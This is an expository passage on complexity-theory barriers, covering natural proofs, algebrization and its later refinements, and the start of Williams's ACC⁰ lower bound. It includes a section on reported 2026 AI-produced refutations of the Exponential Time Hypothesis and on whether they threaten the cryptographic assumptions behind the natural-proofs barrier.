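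The parity proof meets all three conditions, with AC⁰ in place of P/poly. Its property is that fixing some of the input bits never makes the function constant, as long as at least √n bits stay free. This property is useful because, by the argument with random bits, every function in AC⁰ lacks it once n is large. To test for the property, an algorithm can go through every way of setting each bit to 0, setting it to 1 or leaving it free, and read the table entries that remain. It reads 4ⁿ entries in total, which is N².

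The property is also large, because nearly every function has it. If a function has 100 input bits and we fix all but ten, 1,024 entries of its truth table remain, and in a random table they are all equal with probability 2⁻¹⁰²³. There are at most 3¹⁰⁰ ways to choose and fix the 90 bits, fewer than 2¹⁵⁹, so the chance that any of them makes a random function constant is below 2⁻⁸⁶⁴.

The 1987 argument about gates that count modulo 3 does not have this form as first written. Razborov and Rudich rewrote it around the dimension of a space of polynomials. An algorithm can compute this dimension quickly from a function's truth table, and the dimension is large for most functions. Razborov's clique proof is a real exception. Its method applies only to functions that circuits without NOT gates can compute, and a random function is almost never one of them. Arora and Barak note that nobody has found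 a good definition of a random function of this type.

### Why largeness is hard to avoid

A proof about clique needs a property of clique, not of random functions, so largeness may seem an odd requirement. Arora and Barak explain it with formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate. An appealing way to prove that a function needs a large formula is to define a complexity measure μ that is at most 1 for a single input bit or its negation, and for which μ(f AND g) and μ(f OR g) are each at most μ(f) + μ(g). By induction, any formula for f must then read at least μ(f) input bits, counting repeats.

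Suppose the measure gives some function f the large value c. Pick a function g at random, and let h be 1 wherever exactly one of f and g is 1. Then

f = (g AND NOT h) OR (h AND NOT g),

so μ(f) is at most μ(g) + μ(NOT h) + μ(h) + μ(NOT g). Each of these four functions, taken alone, is uniformly random. If fewer than a quarter of all functions had measure c/4 or more, some choice of g would put all four below c/4, and μ(f) would be less than c. So at least a quarter of all functions have measure c/4 or more, and a proof aimed at clique alone has shown that a quarter of all functions are hard.

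Razborov also proved a barrier for a narrower family of measures without relying on any unproven assumption. If μ(f AND g) + μ(f OR g) is never more than μ(f) + μ(g), then μ never exceeds a constant times n. Many approaches to formula size use such measures, so they cannot prove that any function needs formulas of more than linear size.

### The theorem

In a pseudorandom function family, each short secret key k selects a function f_k that is easy to compute from k, but that no efficient test can tell from a random function. This theorem requires that to hold even against tests that read the entire truth table of f_k and run for 2^O(n) steps.

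Suppose someone finds a natural property that is useful against P/poly. Then that person can break every pseudorandom function, in three steps.

1. Fix any key k. A polynomial-size circuit computes the output from the key and the input, and with the bits of k built in it computes f_k. So f_k is in P/poly, and by usefulness it lacks the property.
2. By largeness, a function chosen at random from all functions of n bits has the property with probability at least 1/2ⁿ.
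3. By constructivity, a machine can test for the property in 2^O(n) steps.

The machine therefore accepts none of the functions f_k and at least one in 2ⁿ random functions. Arora and Barak's definition of a pseudorandom function requires the two acceptance rates to differ by less than 1 in 2^(n²), so the f_k are not pseudorandom. If nearly every random function has the property, as in the parity proof, one truth table is enough to tell an f_k from a random function. So if pseudorandom functions exist, no natural property is useful against P/poly. Pseudorandom functions serve as a countermodel here, because they have small circuits but no test of this kind can distinguish them from random functions.

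The parity proof is consistent with the theorem because AC⁰ circuits are too weak to compute pseudorandom functions. Razborov and Rudich pointed out that somewhat stronger circuits probably can compute them. There are candidate pseudorandom functions in TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can solve when they may also use gates that take a majority vote. So natural proofs probably can't even show that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

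### How long the key must be

A test that runs for 2^O(n) steps can try every key of n bits, so the key must be longer. How much longer depends on the cipher. Suppose the best attack on a key of k bits takes 2^√k steps. It then breaks a key of n² bits in 2ⁿ steps, which is within the test's limit. For a key of n³ bits, the attack takes 2^(n^1.5) steps, which exceeds 2^(cn) for every constant c once n is large enough. If n = 100, the truth table has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, the key has a million bits, and the attack takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the tenth power of the size of the table. The key's length is still polynomial in n, so the functions have polynomial-size circuits.

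The same choice works for weaker ciphers. If the best attack takes 2^(k^ε) steps for some fixed ε > 0, a key of n^c bits is long enough whenever c is larger than 1/ε. The theorem therefore assumes only that some pseudorandom function has security of this form for some positive ε, however small. Arora and Barak describe how to build one from a sufficiently hard problem, such as factoring large numbers or computing discrete logarithms. The best published method for factoring a k-bit number on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2^(k^(1/3)) steps, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent, so a cipher based on factoring needs keys longer than n³ bits.

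### A hardness proof that breaks ciphers

A natural proof that clique is outside P/poly would also supply an algorithm that makes many other problems easier. Factoring and discrete logarithms, for example, would have algorithms faster than 2^(n^ε) for every positive ε. But people believe clique is hard for much the same reasons they believe ciphers are secure, namely that long efforts have found nothing fundamentally better than a search.

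The theorem's assumption is also stronger than P ≠ NP. The key of a pseudorandom function is a certificate that can be checked quickly, so if P equaled NP, an attacker could find the key quickly and no pseudorandom functions would exist. The barrier would then disappear, but there would be no lower bound for NP left to prove. If P ≠ NP is true in the strong form that cryptographers rely on, natural proofs cannot prove that any problem is outside P/poly.

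The property of needing more than n^(log n) gates is useful by definition, and it is large because there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions of n bits and far fewer circuits of that size. If pseudorandom functions exist, the property must therefore fail the remaining condition, constructivity, which means that no efficient algorithm can recognize hard functions from their truth tables. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes meta-complexity, the field that has grown up around such questions. Its researchers study the difficulty of proving hardness as a computational problem.

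### Discrete logarithms

For the discrete logarithm problem, the barrier holds without any assumption. Given a prime p and numbers g and y, the discrete logarithm of y is the exponent x for which gˣ leaves the same remainder as y on division by p. With p = 11 and g = 2, the discrete logarithm of 9 is 6, because 2⁶ = 64 leaves remainder 9. Avi Wigderson observed that no natural proof can show that this problem requires circuits of size 2^(n^ε), for any ε > 0.

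If such a proof existed, discrete logarithms would be hard for some inputs. They would then be hard for most inputs, because anyone who can solve random cases can solve all of them. For example, to find the discrete logarithm of 9 to base 2 modulo 11, one can pick a random exponent, say 3, and multiply 9 by 2³ to get 72, which is 6 modulo 11. The solver for random cases returns 9 as the logarithm of 6, and subtracting 3 gives the answer, 6. One can build a pseudorandom function strong enough for the theorem from a problem that is this hard on most inputs. But the natural property in the supposed proof would break that function, which is a contradiction. So either the lower bound is false, or it is true and no natural proof can show it.

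### Giving up largeness or constructivity

The theorem doesn't apply to a lower-bound proof if the property it uses is not large. Diagonalization can avoid largeness because it uses the definition of one specially built problem and establishes nothing about random functions. But diagonalization on its own relativizes, so the 1975 barrier applies to it, and a successful proof has to avoid both barriers.

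In 2008 Timothy Chow showed that weakening the largeness condition slightly is enough to avoid the barrier. He let the fraction of functions with the property fall to about 2^(−q(n)), where q grows slightly faster than any polynomial, and called the resulting properties almost natural. Assuming the same kind of pseudorandom functions as Razborov and Rudich, he proved that some function in NP has a simple, quickly testable property of this kind that is useful against P/poly.

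A cruder construction shows why this is possible. Let m be about 2(log n)², and fix a function of m bits that needs more than n^(log n) gates. Such functions exist because there are fewer circuits of that size or smaller than there are functions of m bits. Now consider all functions of n bits that agree with it when the other n − m bits are 0. None of them has small circuits, and checking the agreement means reading only a small part of the table. With n = 1,024, the condition fixes 2²⁰⁰ of the table's 2¹⁰²⁴ entries. But the construction needs a hard function to start with, and finding one by brute force takes far too long. Chow's property avoids that problem, but only by relying on the cryptographic assumption, which already implies P ≠ NP.

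Arora and Barak hope to get around the barrier by giving up constructivity. They argue that mathematics is full of proofs that give no efficient algorithm, and their example is a theorem of László Lovász about coloring graphs. A Kneser graph has a point for every group of k objects from a set of n, and a line between any two groups that share no object. Lovász used topology to prove that coloring the points so that no line joins two of the same color takes exactly n − 2k + 2 colors. For pairs from five objects, that is three colors. For graphs in general, no one knows an efficient way to show that a given number of colors is too few, and the algorithm that can be extracted from Lovász's proof needs polynomial memory but may take exponential time. Yet the argument for Kneser graphs is not very complicated, because they are so symmetrical.

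Ryan Williams showed in 2013 that constructivity is harder to avoid than this suggests. His theorem is about NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers a machine can check in exponential time. Roughly, for every ordinary class of circuits, some problem in NEXP lies outside the class if and only if some constructive property is useful against the class and at least one function has that property. For part of the argument, suppose that an input to some NEXP problem has certificates, but all of them, read as truth tables, describe functions that need large circuits. Then the procedure that checks certificates for that input is an efficient test that only hard functions pass.

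A proof could still rest on a large property that is hard to test, as Arora and Barak hoped. But if it proves a lower bound for NEXP or any smaller class, a useful property that can be tested quickly also exists, and under the cryptographic assumption that property can't be large. In 2010, Williams had already proved a lower bound for NEXP against constant-depth circuits with counting gates, and his proof does not seem to be natural. Progress on those circuits had stopped in 1987.

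Researchers drew different lessons from the barrier. Arora and Barak recall that it discouraged people so much that they hardly worked on circuit lower bounds. The two came to think this reaction was extreme, and they hoped the next generation would treat the theorem as a guide. Razborov considered the obstacle very serious. He observed that existing lower-bound proofs need only weak theories of arithmetic and conjectured that every proof in such a theory is natural. Arora and Barak replied that some theorems about finite objects, such as Lovász's, use reasoning that doesn't seem to fit into those theories.

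### The 3-SAT claim of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard satisfiability is. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each joining at most three variables or negated variables with OR. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets every condition. Trying every assignment to n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that algorithms cannot shrink this exponent indefinitely, meaning that for some constant ε > 0 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps.

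OpenAI's paper, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, carries the date 17 October, with a revision on 25 October. Anthropic released a separate paper with the same conclusion hours after OpenAI's announcement. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

Because log log n / √log n tends to zero, this is eventually smaller than 2^(εn) for every ε > 0. The algorithms also count the satisfying assignments.

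*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with the help of Anthropic's Claude models, explains how the algorithm works. The algorithm turns the counting problem into one large sum over a network of K nodes. Each pair of nodes shares a string of bits, and each node has a table of numbers indexed by the strings it shares. The answer is the product of the table entries, summed over all choices of strings. The algorithm rewrites the requirement that two nodes agree on their shared string as a combination of added and subtracted terms that each take less computation to evaluate. It then merges groups of nodes and applies the same method to the smaller network.

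Each extra level of this recursion squares the number of nodes and multiplies the exponent per bit by about 1/√2. After j levels, the logarithm of K has grown by a factor of 2ʲ, while the exponent has shrunk by the square root of that, 2^(j/2). This produces the √log n in the running time. The factor log log n comes from an earlier step that breaks formulas with many conditions into formulas with few.

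Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker running time than the paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology expected the proof to survive review. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), he also pointed out that people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the paper's claim.

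Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are helping to organize an independent review. They wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification, and they asked OpenAI for all of its raw data. Williams, who has long doubted the hypothesis, told the news agency AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). The group seems not to have published a verdict yet. Brunner and colleagues, writing in November, treat the hypothesis as false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), from the same month, says only that the two companies' preprints "claim to refute" it.

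### Whether the assumption survives

A fast algorithm for 3-SAT threatens ciphers because one can write "this key produces these outputs" as a formula. The formula has a variable for each of the k bits of the key and, in the usual translation, another for each gate of the circuit that checks it. Even ignoring the extra variables, the claimed algorithm would need about 2^(k log log k / √log k) steps to find the key. Breaking a cipher with security 2^√k would require reducing the exponent to about √k.

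The claimed algorithm comes nowhere near this. Suppose that k is 2^10,000, and ignore the constant hidden in the O. Then log log k / √log k is about 0.13, so the exponent is about 2^9,997, whereas √k is 2^5,000. The gap widens as k grows, because a power of k grows faster than any power of its logarithm. The claimed algorithm is therefore compatible with security of 2^(k^ε) for every ε below 1, and the natural-proofs theorem needs only one positive ε. If the claim holds, it rules out security of 2^(ck), and only for ciphers that are so simple to check that the extra variables hardly matter. Once the formula has many more than k√log k variables, the stated bound is no better than trying every key. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* reports the same difficulty with certain graph problems, whose natural translation into 3-SAT uses about n log n variables.

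Williams asked OpenAI early on whether the algorithm affects encryption. The company had checked and was reasonably confident that it does not, according to Tamindir, which cites TechCrunch. The sizes at which the algorithm becomes useful also suggest that it does not. Majdoddin estimates that the running time proved in Anthropic's paper beats the best earlier methods for general 3-SAT only above about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. His improvements lower that figure only to around 2^(8.6 billion).

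Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. It is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0, and both claimed algorithms are consistent with it. Even if it is false, the natural-proofs barrier could remain. The formula for a key of k bits has at most kᵃ variables for some constant a, so a 3-SAT algorithm with running time 2^(n^δ) gives an attack in about 2^(k^(aδ)) steps. Ruling out every suitable pseudorandom function this way would require such algorithms for every δ > 0.

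The assumption could also fail if 3-SAT is hard only on rare formulas, because ciphers have to be hard to break for nearly every key. Progress against particular ciphers could weaken the case for the assumption without any new algorithm for 3-SAT. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he was "virtually certain", on the word of several sources, that AI companies were holding back cryptographic "bombshells". This is a rumor with no algorithm or named source behind it, and Basu and Sabin add that no AI system has publicly broken a widely used modern cipher. Fast algorithms for factoring and discrete logarithms would eliminate two sources of pseudorandom functions, but the theorem needs only one that works. Even if no source worked, someone who wanted a natural proof would still have to find the property to base it on.

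## Algebrization, 2008

By 2007 complexity theorists had proved several circuit lower bounds that avoided both earlier barriers by combining diagonalization, which is not natural, with arithmetization, which does not relativize. Rahul Santhanam, who had proved one of these bounds, stressed that nobody knew how much further the combination could go. It might even have been enough to prove P ≠ NP. In 2008 Aaronson and Wigderson's *Algebrization* ruled out that possibility with a third barrier, which covers nearly everything arithmetization had achieved.

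### The lower bound for PP

PP is the class of problems for which some polynomial-time machine that flips coins gives the right answer with probability above 1/2. The margin can be so small that repeating the run doesn't help in practice. One of the hardest problems in PP is deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. Anyone who could answer such questions quickly could also count the satisfying assignments exactly, by binary search.

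In 2004 N. V. Vinodchandran proved that for every fixed k, some problem in PP needs circuits with more than nᵏ gates. The hard problem can change with k, so this does not show that PP is outside P/poly. It does show that PP does not have linear-size circuits. Aaronson then constructed an oracle with which all of PP does have linear-size circuits, so the proof cannot relativize.

The proof uses two more classes. Σ₂ contains the problems of the form "is there a y such that, for every z, a quick check succeeds?" Ravi Kannan had shown by diagonalization in 1982 that for every k, some problem in Σ₂ needs more than nᵏ gates. MA is like NP, except that the machine checking the certificate may flip coins and has a small chance of error. There are two cases:

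- If PP is not in P/poly, some problem in PP needs more than nᵏ gates for every k, and the proof is finished.
- If PP is in P/poly, small circuits can count satisfying assignments. Such a circuit can serve as a certificate, because the checker can make it play the prover in the sumcheck protocol and will probably catch it if it counts wrongly. Counting problems are therefore in MA. By a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, the ability to count is enough to solve every problem in Σ₂, so MA contains Kannan's hard problem. PP contains MA, so it contains the hard problem too.

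The sumcheck protocol is the only step that does not relativize, so the relativization barrier doesn't apply to the proof. The natural-proofs barrier doesn't apply either, because Kannan's problem comes from diagonalization. Harry Buhrman, Fortnow and Thomas Thierauf had used the same combination in 1998 to prove that MA_EXP, the exponential-time version of MA, is not in P/poly. Under standard assumptions MA equals NP, so a proof that NEXP is not in P/poly might have seemed close.

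### Low-degree extensions

A low-degree extension of an oracle is a polynomial that gives the same answers as the oracle on strings of zeros and ones but is also defined at other numbers. Its degree in each variable must stay below a fixed constant, and the arithmetic is done in a finite number system, such as the integers modulo a prime.

Suppose an oracle A contains the two-bit strings 00, 10 and 11 but not 01. To extend it, take for each string a product that equals 1 on that string and 0 on the other three, multiply it by the oracle's answer, and add up the results:

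Ã(x, y) = 1·(1 − x)(1 − y) + 0·(1 − x)y + 1·x(1 − y) + 1·xy = 1 − y + xy.

This matches the oracle's answers of 1, 0, 1 and 1 on 00, 01, 10 and 11. At x = 5 and y = 3 it gives 1 − 3 + 15 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. The four products are 8, −12, −10 and 15 at that point, so changing any one of the oracle's answers would change the result.

The polynomial is multilinear, meaning that no variable is raised to a power above one, and it is the only multilinear extension of A. If squares are allowed, A has many other extensions. For example, adding 4x(1 − x) keeps the same values when every variable is zero or one, but changes the value at (5, 3) to 10 modulo 11.

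Ali Juma, Valentine Kabanets, Charles Rackoff and Amir Shpilka noticed that a single query to a multilinear extension can count the n-bit strings in the oracle. The count is the extension's value at (½, …, ½) multiplied by 2ⁿ. Modulo 11, ½ is 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves remainder 1. In the example, Ã(6, 6) = 1 − 6 + 36 = 31, which leaves remainder 9. Multiplying 9 by 2² gives 36, which leaves remainder 3, the number of strings in A.

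### The definition

Write Cᴬ for a class whose machines have the oracle A, and C^Ã for the same class with a low-degree extension. Aaronson and Wigderson define two cases:

- The inclusion "D contains C" algebrizes if D^Ã contains Cᴬ, for every oracle A and every low-degree extension Ã.
- The separation "D does not contain C" algebrizes if Dᴬ does not contain C^Ã, for every A and Ã.

In both cases the extension goes to the class whose extra power makes the statement easier to satisfy. A proof algebrizes if it stays valid after this change. A single pair A and Ã for which the changed statement is false is enough to show that the original statement needs non-algebrizing methods.

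Only one side gets the extension, partly so that every relativizing result algebrizes automatically. If Dᴬ contains Cᴬ, then D^Ã also contains Cᴬ, because a machine with the extension can query it only on zeros and ones. If both sides had the extension, this would no longer be clear.

The other reason is that Aaronson and Wigderson could not prove the symmetric version of IP = PSPACE. The one-sided version is easy to prove. With an ordinary oracle, only the verifier's last step failed, and the verifier can now complete it by querying Ã for the missing values. So IP^Ã contains PSPACEᴬ, provided the PSPACE machine's queries have polynomial length. But a PSPACE machine with access to Ã could also do other things with the values, such as inspect their individual binary digits, and the protocol has no polynomial to represent those operations.

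The lower bound for PP algebrizes for the same reason. Its sumcheck step works with the extension, and its other steps relativize.

### Oracles for P versus NP

The oracle that blocks algebrizing proofs of P ≠ NP is the one used in 1975, a PSPACE-complete problem A. Let Ã be its multilinear extension. A machine with polynomial memory can compute any value of Ã by adding up the 2ⁿ terms one at a time. It can therefore simulate an NP machine that queries Ã, so NP^Ã is contained in PSPACE, which equals Pᴬ.

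Ruling out algebrizing proofs of P = NP is harder. The problem is again to decide whether the oracle contains any string of length n, but the machine can now query the extension too, and one well-chosen query might reveal the answer. Aaronson and Wigderson show that if the machine makes fewer than 2ⁿ queries and every answer is 0, the oracle could still contain a string of length n.

1. Look for a multilinear polynomial m that is 0 at all t queried points. Its values on the 2ⁿ strings are the unknowns, and each query gives one linear equation. With t equations, at least 2ⁿ − t of the unknowns can be set to 1.
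2. Choose a string w with m(w) = 1, and multiply m by the product that equals 1 on w and 0 on every other string.

The resulting polynomial is 0 at every queried point, 1 on w, and 0 on all other strings, and no variable is raised above the second power. It therefore extends the oracle that contains only w.

For example, suppose that n = 2 and the machine has asked for the value at (5, 3), modulo 11. The polynomial m = 1 + 4(1 − x)(1 − y) equals 33 there, which is 0 modulo 11. It equals 5 on the string 00 and 1 on 01, 10 and 11. Because of the 5, m doesn't extend any oracle, but xy·m extends the oracle that contains only 11, since it is 1 on 11 and 0 on the other three strings. It is also 0 at (5, 3), so the machine can't distinguish it from the zero polynomial, which extends the empty oracle. The multilinear extension of the same oracle is xy, whose value of 4 at (5, 3) would have revealed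 the string.

The rest of the construction follows Baker, Gill and Solovay, adding the string w whenever a machine answers no. This gives a pair A, Ã for which P^Ã does not contain NPᴬ. Together with the PSPACE-complete oracle, this means no algebrizing proof can settle P versus NP in either direction.

Randomized machines do no better. If w and the extension are random, a machine that makes t queries finds w with probability at most t/2ⁿ. So no algebrizing proof can show that all NP problems have fast randomized algorithms.

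### Lower bounds from communication

Aaronson and Wigderson also derived query lower bounds from communication complexity, which studies how many bits two people must exchange to compute something when each holds half of the input. Suppose Alice has the oracle's answers on strings that start with 0, and Bob has its answers on strings that start with 1. In the two-bit example, Alice can calculate that her strings contribute 8 to Ã(5, 3), and Bob can calculate that his contribute −10 + 15 = 5. If Alice sends Bob the point and her 8, he can add his 5 to get the value, 13.

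In this way, Alice and Bob can simulate any algorithm that queries the multilinear extension. For each query, they exchange about n log q bits if the number system has q elements. So if they need to exchange many bits to determine some property of the oracle, an algorithm needs many queries to determine it.

The standard hard case is disjointness, in which Alice and Bob each have a list of N bits and want to know whether both have a 1 in the same position. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved that Alice and Bob must exchange a number of bits proportional to N, even if they use a randomized method. With N = 2ⁿ⁻¹, a randomized algorithm therefore needs at least about 2ⁿ/(n log q) queries to the extension.

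The link also applies to other kinds of algorithm. For example, Alexander Razborov's lower bound for quantum communication yields a pair A and Ã for which fast quantum algorithms with access to Ã cannot solve every problem in NPᴬ. *On the Power of Statistical Zero Knowledge* (2016) uses the same link to show that arithmetization alone cannot prove that PP contains NISZK, a class defined by proofs that reveal almost nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

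The method works for multilinear extensions, where the construction with w fails, but its hard problems are less natural than searching for a string in the oracle. Aaronson and Wigderson also did not know how to use the method for their result on NEXP, which needs an oracle that makes circuits powerful.

### The oracle for NEXP

Ruling out an algebrizing proof that NEXP is outside P/poly requires an oracle A that lets small circuits solve every problem in NEXP^Ã. The idea is to write the answers into A where they are unlikely to affect the NEXP machines' computations.

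For inputs of length n, the construction considers the first n machines on a list of all machines that run for at most 2ⁿ steps and check a certificate. Each machine has 2ⁿ possible inputs, so there are n·2ⁿ machine-input pairs. The oracle has 2⁴ⁿ strings of length 4n in which to store the answers. But the machines can query those strings, so storing one answer might change another.

The construction first makes as many pairs accept as it can. A machine accepts if one of its certificates works, and checking a certificate takes at most 2ⁿ queries. So whenever some choice of at most 2ⁿ values of the extension would force another pair to accept, the construction fixes those values permanently. When no such choice remains, it has fixed at most n·2²ⁿ values. By the same linear algebra as before, it can still choose the oracle's answers freely on all but n·2²ⁿ of the strings. It then writes the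 answer for each pair on one of these free strings. This can't cause another pair to accept, because the construction would have forced that pair to accept in the first stage.

A circuit also has to find the right string. The construction assigns each pair a string by a simple rule, then flips the same selection of bits in every string so that all the results are free strings. For n = 10 there are 10,240 pairs, and at most about 10.5 million of the 1.1 trillion strings are not free. A random selection of bits therefore fails for at least one pair with probability below 0.1, so a selection that works for all of them exists. A circuit of linear size can have that selection built in and needs only one query to A.

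The lower bound for MA_EXP algebrizes, so no pair A and Ã gives that class polynomial-size circuits. The oracle result concerns general circuits, so it doesn't conflict with Williams's later lower bound for NEXP against a restricted kind of circuit.

### What algebrizes and what does not

| Statement | What Aaronson and Wigderson found |
|---|---|
| IP = PSPACE | Known, and algebrizes |
| Interactive proofs with several provers cover NEXP | Known, and algebrizes |
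| For each k, some problem in PP needs more than nᵏ gates | Known, and algebrizes |
| MA_EXP is not in P/poly | Known, and algebrizes |
| P = NP | Needs other methods |
| P ≠ NP | Needs other methods |
| Every problem with a fast randomized algorithm is in P | Needs other methods |
| NP problems have fast randomized or quantum algorithms | Needs other methods |
| Some problem in NP needs more than linear-size circuits | Needs other methods |
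| NEXP is not in P/poly | Needs other methods |

The barrier explains why the bounds for PP and MA_EXP had not led to similar ones for NP and NEXP. It doesn't cover every result that was already known. Andy Drucker found a sense in which the PCP theorem fails to algebrize. This theorem states that NP problems have certificates that a randomized checker can verify by reading only a constant number of bits. Aaronson and Wigderson also acknowledged that their results reveal comparatively little about non-relativizing methods other than arithmetization. They listed problems that algebrizing methods might still solve, such as proving that for every k some problem in MA itself needs more than nᵏ gates.

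Aaronson and Wigderson argued that arithmetization falls short because it uses too little information about the formula. It turns a small formula into a polynomial, then uses only the fact that the polynomial has low degree and is easy to evaluate. A polynomial that comes from a small formula has much more structure. If the formula has at most b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ candidate polynomials, and each query at a random point will very probably eliminate at least half of the remaining wrong ones. About b queries are therefore enough to determine the polynomial, and so whether the formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows how to do the elimination efficiently.

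They also tested two ways around the barrier. One is to arithmetize a formula, write the polynomial's values in binary, and arithmetize again. Repeating this any number of times can't prove P ≠ NP, because each new extension of a PSPACE-complete oracle is still computable with polynomial memory. They did not know whether two rounds would be enough for NEXP. The other is to replace numbers with matrices, which doesn't help with P versus NP either if the matrices have polynomial size.

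### Problems with the definition

Relativizing inclusions can be chained. If Dᴬ contains Cᴬ and Eᴬ contains Dᴬ, then Eᴬ contains Cᴬ. Algebrizing inclusions don't obviously chain, because the first one ends with D^Ã and the second starts with Dᴬ. Chaining them requires giving E an extension of the extension Ã. Aaronson and Wigderson suspected that algebrization isn't transitive.

Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova (2009) pointed out in *An Axiomatic Approach to Algebrization* that several statements that each algebrize might together imply one that does not. For example, someone might find a class C with algebrizing proofs that NEXP contains C and that C is not in P/poly. Together these would imply that NEXP is not in P/poly, a statement that does not algebrize. No one has found such a class, but the 2008 theorem doesn't rule it out. The definition of algebrization also covers only inclusions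 and separations, while many theorems have a more complicated form.

This is a serious gap because a barrier result is meant to rule out whole proofs, and a proof has many steps. Impagliazzo and colleagues closed it by using axioms, since anything that follows from provable statements is itself provable. They started from an unpublished 1992 theory by Sanjeev Arora, Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani, which describes polynomial-time computation only through general properties, such as being able to combine two functions into one. The worlds that satisfy the theory are essentially those where every machine has the same oracle, so the theory cannot settle P versus NP.

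They added to this an axiom called Arithmetic Checkability. It states that every problem in NP has a low-degree polynomial f, computable in polynomial time, such that the answer on input x is yes exactly when f(x, y) ≠ 0 for some certificate y. The axiom holds for ordinary computation and for some arbitrarily powerful oracles, including a family that Fortnow built in 1994 by endlessly adding extensions of extensions.

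The new theory proves IP = PSPACE and the lower bound for MA_EXP, and it cannot settle P versus NP. However, it cannot prove that interactive proofs with several provers cover all of NEXP, even though that theorem has a known algebraic proof. Impagliazzo and colleagues recover only a version in which the NEXP machine's queries have polynomial length.

*Affine Relativization* (Aydinlioglu and Bach, 2017) restored the symmetry instead. An inclusion relativizes affinely if, for every oracle, it holds when both classes have access to the oracle's multilinear extension. Such inclusions can be chained, as in 1975. The paper also proved that IP = PSPACE holds in this form. The proof needs multilinear extensions, and it is unclear whether the result still holds if the extension can contain squared variables. This makes barriers harder to prove, because several of the 2008 oracles used squares to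 hide a string.

### The Missing-String problem

*New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (Chen, Hu and Ren, 2025) derives such oracles from communication complexity after all. It builds on the Missing-String problem, which Nikhil Vyas and Williams introduced in 2023. Given a list of fewer than 2ⁿ n-bit strings, the task is to output a string not on the list. Proving a circuit lower bound has the same form, because it requires a truth table that is missing from the list of all truth tables of small circuits. If finding a missing string takes many queries, there are oracles with which large complexity classes have small circuits.

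For algebrization, dividing the list between Alice and Bob would make the problem too easy, because they could count how many of their strings come before a given string in alphabetical order and use binary search to find one that neither of them has. Chen and colleagues instead gave Alice and Bob m strings each, with m below 2^(n/2), and required them to find a string that cannot be made by combining one of Alice's strings with one of Bob's by XOR, which puts a 1 wherever the two differ. If Alice has 0000 and 0011 and Bob has 0101 and 1000, the combinations are 0101, 1000, 0110 and 1011, and any of the other twelve strings is a correct answer.

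Guessing at random usually works, with an error probability of at most m²/2ⁿ. But a circuit lower bound needs one specific hard function, and random guessing gives a different string each time. Chen and colleagues proved that reducing the error to 2⁻⁵ⁿ takes a number of bits proportional to m when m is at least 20n, which is nearly as much as sending a whole list. This holds even if Alice and Bob may keep only the runs in which some chosen event occurs, however unlikely that event is.

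They derived three barriers, all with multilinear extensions:

- The known lower bound for exponential-time MA shows that circuits must be large at infinitely many input lengths, but perhaps not at all of them. For the version of the class that allows restrictions on the inputs, no algebrizing proof can extend the bound to every sufficiently large length.
- No algebrizing proof can show that randomized exponential-time machines solve problems beyond linear-size circuits. Aaronson and Wigderson had a similar result with squares. The new one also rules out proofs that relativize affinely.
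- The known bound for exponential-time MA applies to circuit sizes below "half-exponential", meaning functions h for which h(h(n)) is about 2ⁿ. For a natural part of the class, which includes the hard problem in the known proof, algebrizing methods cannot go beyond that size. The question remains open for the whole class.

Chen and colleagues write that every superpolynomial lower bound they know of on the size of unrestricted circuits algebrizes.

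## Circuit lower bounds that passed the barriers, 2010–2026

In November 2010 Ryan Williams proved that some problem in NEXP lies outside ACC⁰. ACC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates plus gates that test whether the number of ones among their inputs is divisible by a fixed number. Williams's method turns a slightly faster algorithm for analyzing a type of circuit into a proof that circuits of that type cannot solve some hard problem. In *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound*, Williams (2011) describes the proof from the viewpoint of someone trying to discover it.

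### Why a faster algorithm helps

Circuit satisfiability asks whether any input makes a given circuit output 1. With n inputs, trying them all takes 2ⁿ evaluations. Williams explains in *Some Ways of Thinking Algorithmically About Impossibility* that an algorithm that can only run the circuit and look at its output cannot do better. As with the oracle B of 1975, the only satisfying input might be one that the algorithm has not tried, and even a small circuit can output 1 on just a single input.

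Any algorithm that beats exhaustive search must therefore use the arrangement of the gates. Such an algorithm would also reveal a weakness of circuits, because a satisfying input would be harder to hide in a circuit than in an oracle.

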